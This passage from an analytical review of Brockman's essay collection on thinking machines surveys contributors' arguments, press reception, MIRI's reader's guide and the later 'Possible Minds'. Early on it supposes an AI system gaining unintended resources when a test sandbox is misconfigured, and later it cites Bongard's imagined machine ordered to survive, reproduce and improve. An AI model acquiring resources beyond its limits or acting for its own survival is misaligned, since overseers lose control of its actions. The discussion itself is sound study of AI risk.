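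His reassurance about step 4 is less convincing. He says that limiting a new system's resources is easy in practice because engineers do it every day when they run tests, and he dismisses as science fiction the "devious" machine that talks people into giving it more. But a limit can also fail by accident. For example, testers might tell a system it is in a simulation when a misconfiguration has connected it to the internet. The system would then have resources that nobody meant to give it, and the more capable it was, the more harm the mistake could do.

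### Forecasts of slow progress

Nobody can judge the forecast by the founders of DeepMind yet, because a generation hasn't passed since they made it. On Edge, they describe the remaining work as a job for talented researchers with plenty of computing power. Tallinn points out that AI can develop further technologies, which suggests how this work might go faster. If machines do part of the research, there will be less time for safety work than the founders expected.

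That possibility is a problem for Pinker too, whose confidence that people with screwdrivers could keep machines in check depended on slow progress. It also suggests a gap in Dietterich's plan to limit what a machine may pass on to the machines it creates. Those limits don't cover people, who can run much of his loop themselves by giving more computing power to models that earlier models helped to design.

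Dobelli's forecast of more than 1,000 years is a different kind of claim because it is about self-awareness. A machine might do excellent research without being self-aware, so new capabilities don't refute the forecast. For the same reason, the forecast offers little reassurance to anyone worried about catastrophe.

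## How did reviewers and other readers take the book?

The book had few reviewers. Most liked it, and outright hostile reviews are hard to find, but some of the warmest praise came from people who had written essays for it. Readers got quite different impressions of how worried the contributors were.

### Early responses to the website

Press coverage in early 2015 was about the answers on the website, since the book did not exist yet. According to Edge's list of press coverage, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in Munich published nine people's answers in three parts that January, leaving out Bostrom, Russell and Yudkowsky. *El Mundo* in Madrid chose only four people's answers: those of Bostrom, the best-known worrier; Dennett and Pinker, two of the best-known sceptics; and the physicist Frank Wilczek.

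In February, one columnist on the list wrote a thoroughly hostile piece about Edge's discussion of Lanier's talk the previous November, not about the book itself. The columnist objected to a debate in which people must accept robots and superintelligence as settled before any of it exists, and found only Lanier and Brooks worth reading.

### Did anyone in the book predict disaster?

Kirkus Reviews, an American magazine that covers books before publication, reviewed this one in July 2015, three months before it went on sale. The unnamed reviewer found the essays lively and only occasionally turgid, and recommended the book to readers who wanted "thoughtful answers to big questions". The reviewer also addressed the danger of thinking machines: "Some observers—but none in this book—predict that Armageddon will follow."

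That may be literally true, because the contributors who worry most tend to warn of what could happen if designers get something wrong, rather than predict that it will. But anyone who read only the review would think the subject hardly came up. Russell writes of "perhaps even species-ending problems if the machines are more capable than humans". In a passage that MIRI excerpts, the roboticist Joshua Bongard imagines three machines with different orders. One pulls broken widgets off a conveyor belt, and another teaches a displaced worker. The third has orders to survive, reproduce and improve, and Bongard thinks it would teach people the most about thinking but leave them very little time to learn it. He expects researchers to discover how to build all three eventually.

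In *The Great AI Swindle*, Evans (2015) calls a preoccupation with superintelligent machines "the smart person's Kool Aid". He doesn't deny that such machines could be dangerous, but he thinks other risks this century are more probable and more pressing.

The Kirkus reviewer also states as fact that computers won't consider their own interests unless programmers design them to. This is roughly Schank's view, but Omohundro argues the opposite in the book's fourth essay. The reviewer doesn't mention this disagreement, which is one of the book's main disputes.

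The Kirkus reviewer also reports the view Freeman Dyson gave in his three sentences, that true thinking machines will not appear in the foreseeable future, and adds that few contributors disagree. Marcus and Dobelli do side with Dyson. But Tegmark says it would be foolish to dismiss human-level machines within a lifetime as science fiction, and the NASA astrophysicist John Mather expected AI to become real "quite soon", according to a Spanish-language article on Edge's list. Others reject Dyson's premise that no thinking machines exist. Church and the physicist Sean Carroll count human beings as thinking machines, and Pentland says that a global AI has already been born. The article's writer found a very broad consensus that thinking machines would arrive sooner or later, which fits the Kirkus account only if "later" means beyond the foreseeable future.

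Edge carries excerpts from two February 2016 notices without naming the outlets. *Book excerpt*, dated 10 February, introduces an extract and says that few contributors are as pessimistic as Hawking but that most agree people should be busy thinking through how to live with such machines. This is a fairer summary than Kirkus's, though "most" overstates the agreement, since many of the essays are about something else. *Decoding artificial intelligence* (2016), dated 14 February, mostly describes the format. A German notice from June 2018, also listed on Edge, finds pessimistic and optimistic assessments in equal measure, which overstates the pessimism about as much as Kirkus understates it.

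### Praise from contributors

Popova reviewed the book six days after publication on her own site, The Marginalian, then called Brain Pickings. She says in the review that she is a contributor, and she quotes her own essay at length. HarperCollins then used her phrase "an immeasurably stimulating read" on its page for the book. It credits the phrase to Brain Pickings and doesn't mention that the reviewer was a contributor.

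Popova quotes twelve essays, including her own, and groups most of them under three themes. The first is that AI is already part of ordinary life. Eno, for example, traces his morning porridge back through the stove, the oil field and thousands of years of accumulated human skill, and concludes that people have long lived happily with artificial intelligence. The second is what separates machine thought from human thought. Gopnik writes that computers are good at testing hypotheses but that nobody knows how small children come up with such good, unusual ones. The third is moral responsibility, where Popova gives most of the space to Dennett. She presents his worry about clueless machines as the right one, in place of "our misplaced fears".

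Of the passages Popova quotes, only one by Hillis comes close to the problem of giving machines the right goals. He calls machines that build smarter machines "the most important design problem of all time" and wants designers to give them the values that make people human. Popova doesn't mention Bostrom, Russell, Yudkowsky, Omohundro, Tegmark or Tallinn. Her selection is a fair guide to what a literary reader might enjoy, but it includes almost nothing of the argument that prompted the question.

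Popova's own essay makes this more striking. She writes that if machines ever become moral and imaginative, "Their ideals will not be our ideals, but they will be ideals nonetheless." Yudkowsky, whose essay comes two places before hers, could accept that the machines' ideals will not be ours, but he sees that difference as the danger, because a very powerful mind would probably get what it wanted. Popova treats it as a reason for people to be less narrow about what counts as thought.

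Michael Shermer, a science writer who also wrote an essay for the book, drew on Pinker's contribution in a February 2017 column that Edge excerpts. Shermer argues that doomsday scenarios often rest on a false analogy between natural and artificial intelligence, and he quotes Pinker on the "alpha-male psychology" behind them. Following Pinker, he adds that it is "equally possible" that AI will develop along female lines and have no wish to dominate. Shermer probably didn't mean "equally possible" as a probability, but an even chance of domineering machines would be a very good reason for alarm.

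HarperCollins also quotes *New Scientist*: "Once again, cultural wizard John Brockman has stirred up the intellectual waters". The publisher doesn't say which book the magazine was reviewing, and the words would suit almost any volume in the series. The quotation probably isn't about *This Idea Must Die*, because Powell's, an American bookseller, gives a different *New Scientist* line for that book, beginning "Garrulous and argumentative". It might be about this book or an earlier one, so without the original article it is weak evidence that *New Scientist* reviewed the 2015 book.

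### Two outside critics

The best independent review is *What I think about What to Think About Machines That Think*, by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2015). He compares the Brockman collections to books of poetry, which he tends to read too fast to digest. He thinks many contributors express important points very well in the few pages they had, and he quotes Yudkowsky and Tegmark at length. He acknowledges that his own views are close to theirs and that he had read only a minority of the essays, mostly by people whose opinions he already knew.

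Häggström complains that many writers call an intelligence explosion extremely unlikely or impossible, but hardly any offer more than slogans. He had hoped that Dennett would do better, but Dennett compares the idea to an urban legend and moves on to a danger he considers more pressing. Häggström's complaint is fair, because Dennett gives no reason to think an intelligence explosion unlikely. Even if he was writing about priorities and not probabilities, ranking two dangers requires some idea of how likely each is.

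The complaint is too sweeping, however, when applied to the whole debate. Dietterich's four steps and Norvig's objection to treating intelligence as a superpower are arguments, whatever their faults. Häggström doesn't mention either essay.

Häggström also quotes Dyson's contribution in full and says it has little or no substance, only wit. The Kirkus reviewer had presented the same few sentences as the view of most contributors, and Popova had introduced Dyson as a man "of great wisdom on the future of science". Häggström's judgment is more convincing, because Dyson says what he believes without giving a reason for it.

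The other substantial criticism came from Sedlmaier (2017), whose *Where Avant-Garde Thinking Reflects The Present* assessed twenty years of Edge for the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung*, using the book's new German edition as an example. He enjoyed what he called a "slugfest between scientists" but objected that experts who must write briefly for everyone are tempted into a "semi-precise or speculative approach", which fits poorly with Edge's scientific ambitions. He was also irritated by the preface because, by his account, Brockman notes with relief that none of the essays invokes popular science fiction. Sedlmaier thinks this ignores how many scientists first became interested in science through fiction.

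If Brockman did claim that, he was wrong, because Wissner-Gross invokes Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics and the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling is a contributor. Sedlmaier's point about imprecision is more serious, and it applies to both sides of the argument about danger, which Sedlmaier himself doesn't discuss. Yudkowsky has room to assert that giving powerful machines good goals will be hard, but not to show how hard, and Brooks has no room to say what evidence would change his mind.

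### MIRI's guide

Rob Bensinger of MIRI compiled the most useful reader's guide, *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*. He calls the book a "good quick-and-dirty tour of common ideas about smarter-than-human AI", but says it is too long for most people. He quotes a passage from each of the 32 "argumentative essays" by computer scientists and software engineers, about what AI systems might want or what they might lead to. He says MIRI was especially interested in computer professionals because it studies AI built from scratch. In a footnote, he adds that they aren't uniquely qualified to make predictions, since psychology, economics and several other fields are also relevant.

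He applies the criterion loosely, since the list includes the physicists Gershenfeld and Seth Lloyd and the publisher Tim O'Reilly. But the list doesn't look rigged, because it excludes Bostrom, Tegmark and Harris, who would have strengthened MIRI's case, as well as Pinker and Dennett, who would have weakened it.

Bensinger discloses MIRI's ties to Omohundro, Russell, Tallinn and Yudkowsky. By a rough count, only six of the guide's 32 excerpts are mainly about the harm that very capable machines could do. Those four contributors wrote four of the six, and Bongard and Dietterich wrote the others. At least as many excerpts play the danger down. The engineer Bart Kosko, for example, describes the algorithms as vast numbers of additions and multiplications that won't "wake up one day and take over the world". MIRI had an obvious interest in making the worry look widespread among computer scientists,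 but its guide suggests that the worry was not widespread in this book.

Bensinger also had to correct his post. The first version said that the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder of work on AI risk, had cited the book as broadly representative of the arguments against treating that risk as important. Open Philanthropy had actually cited *The Myth of AI*, Lanier's talk with its replies. The mix-up is understandable because many of the same people wrote for both, but the description would have fitted the book badly, since it also includes arguments for taking the risk seriously. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit headed by Tegmark, republished the guide.

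### Germany and the classroom

S. Fischer published Jürgen Schröder's German translation as a paperback in July 2017. The German title replaces "machines that think" with "artificial intelligence". Edge lists a favourable German review under 12 July without naming its source, but a blog repost from that August credits it to netzpolitik, a German news site about digital rights. The reviewer found the book stimulating and entertaining, and began with the suggestion that "designed intelligence" might be a better name for the field. The reviewer also quoted Brockman's questions about civil rights and empathy from the introduction, so at least that part of the online prompt appears in the German book.

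AI4K12, a US project that supports teaching AI in schools, lists the book for "high school and up". It describes the book as written for educated laymen but accessible to high-school students, and varied enough to interest professional researchers. The book's short, self-contained essays suit a classroom. But AI4K12 files it under "AI and Cognition" and describes its subject as human and machine intelligence and consciousness, so a teacher looking for something on the risks of AI could easily pass over it.

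### Possible Minds

Brockman returned to the subject with a much smaller group in *Possible Minds* (Brockman, 2019), a collection of 25 essays. He gave the contributors a common starting point, Norbert Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a book about automation and society. Sixteen of the 25 authors had written for the 2015 book. Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Omohundro and Dietterich had also written for it but did not contribute to the new one.

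Danger is nevertheless much easier to find in the later book. Russell's essay, 125th in the earlier book, is now third. Its title, "The Purpose Put into the Machine", comes from Wiener's warning that people had better be sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they really want. Tegmark and Tallinn, who are both worried, come directly before Pinker, their best-known critic. Tom Griffiths and Anca Dragan write later in the book about how a machine might work out what people want. Tallinn is blunter than he was in 2015. The summary of his essay describes a runaway process "that will likely kill everyone", so no reviewer could have said that nobody in the later book foresaw Armageddon.

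*Publishers Weekly*, in a line quoted on Edge, thought the contributors agreed that the major question was what dangers AI might present to humankind. That is too simple a summary of a collection with essays on art history and the rights of machines. Selinger (2019), in *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, saw broader themes, about how AI is shaping society now and how more general systems might do so later. He attributed this breadth partly to the contributors' very different research interests. *Possible Minds?* (2019), a notice excerpted on Edge, likewise calls the contributors a more eclectic group than those in Martin Ford's *Architects of Intelligence*, a rival book published a few months earlier.

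*Possible Minds* is probably the better of Brockman's two books for a newcomer who wants to understand the argument about AI's dangers, because the main positions are close together and it has few enough essays to read them all. The 2015 book is better for learning what a wide circle of clever people, most of whom did not work on AI, thought of it when they still had little reason to think about it.
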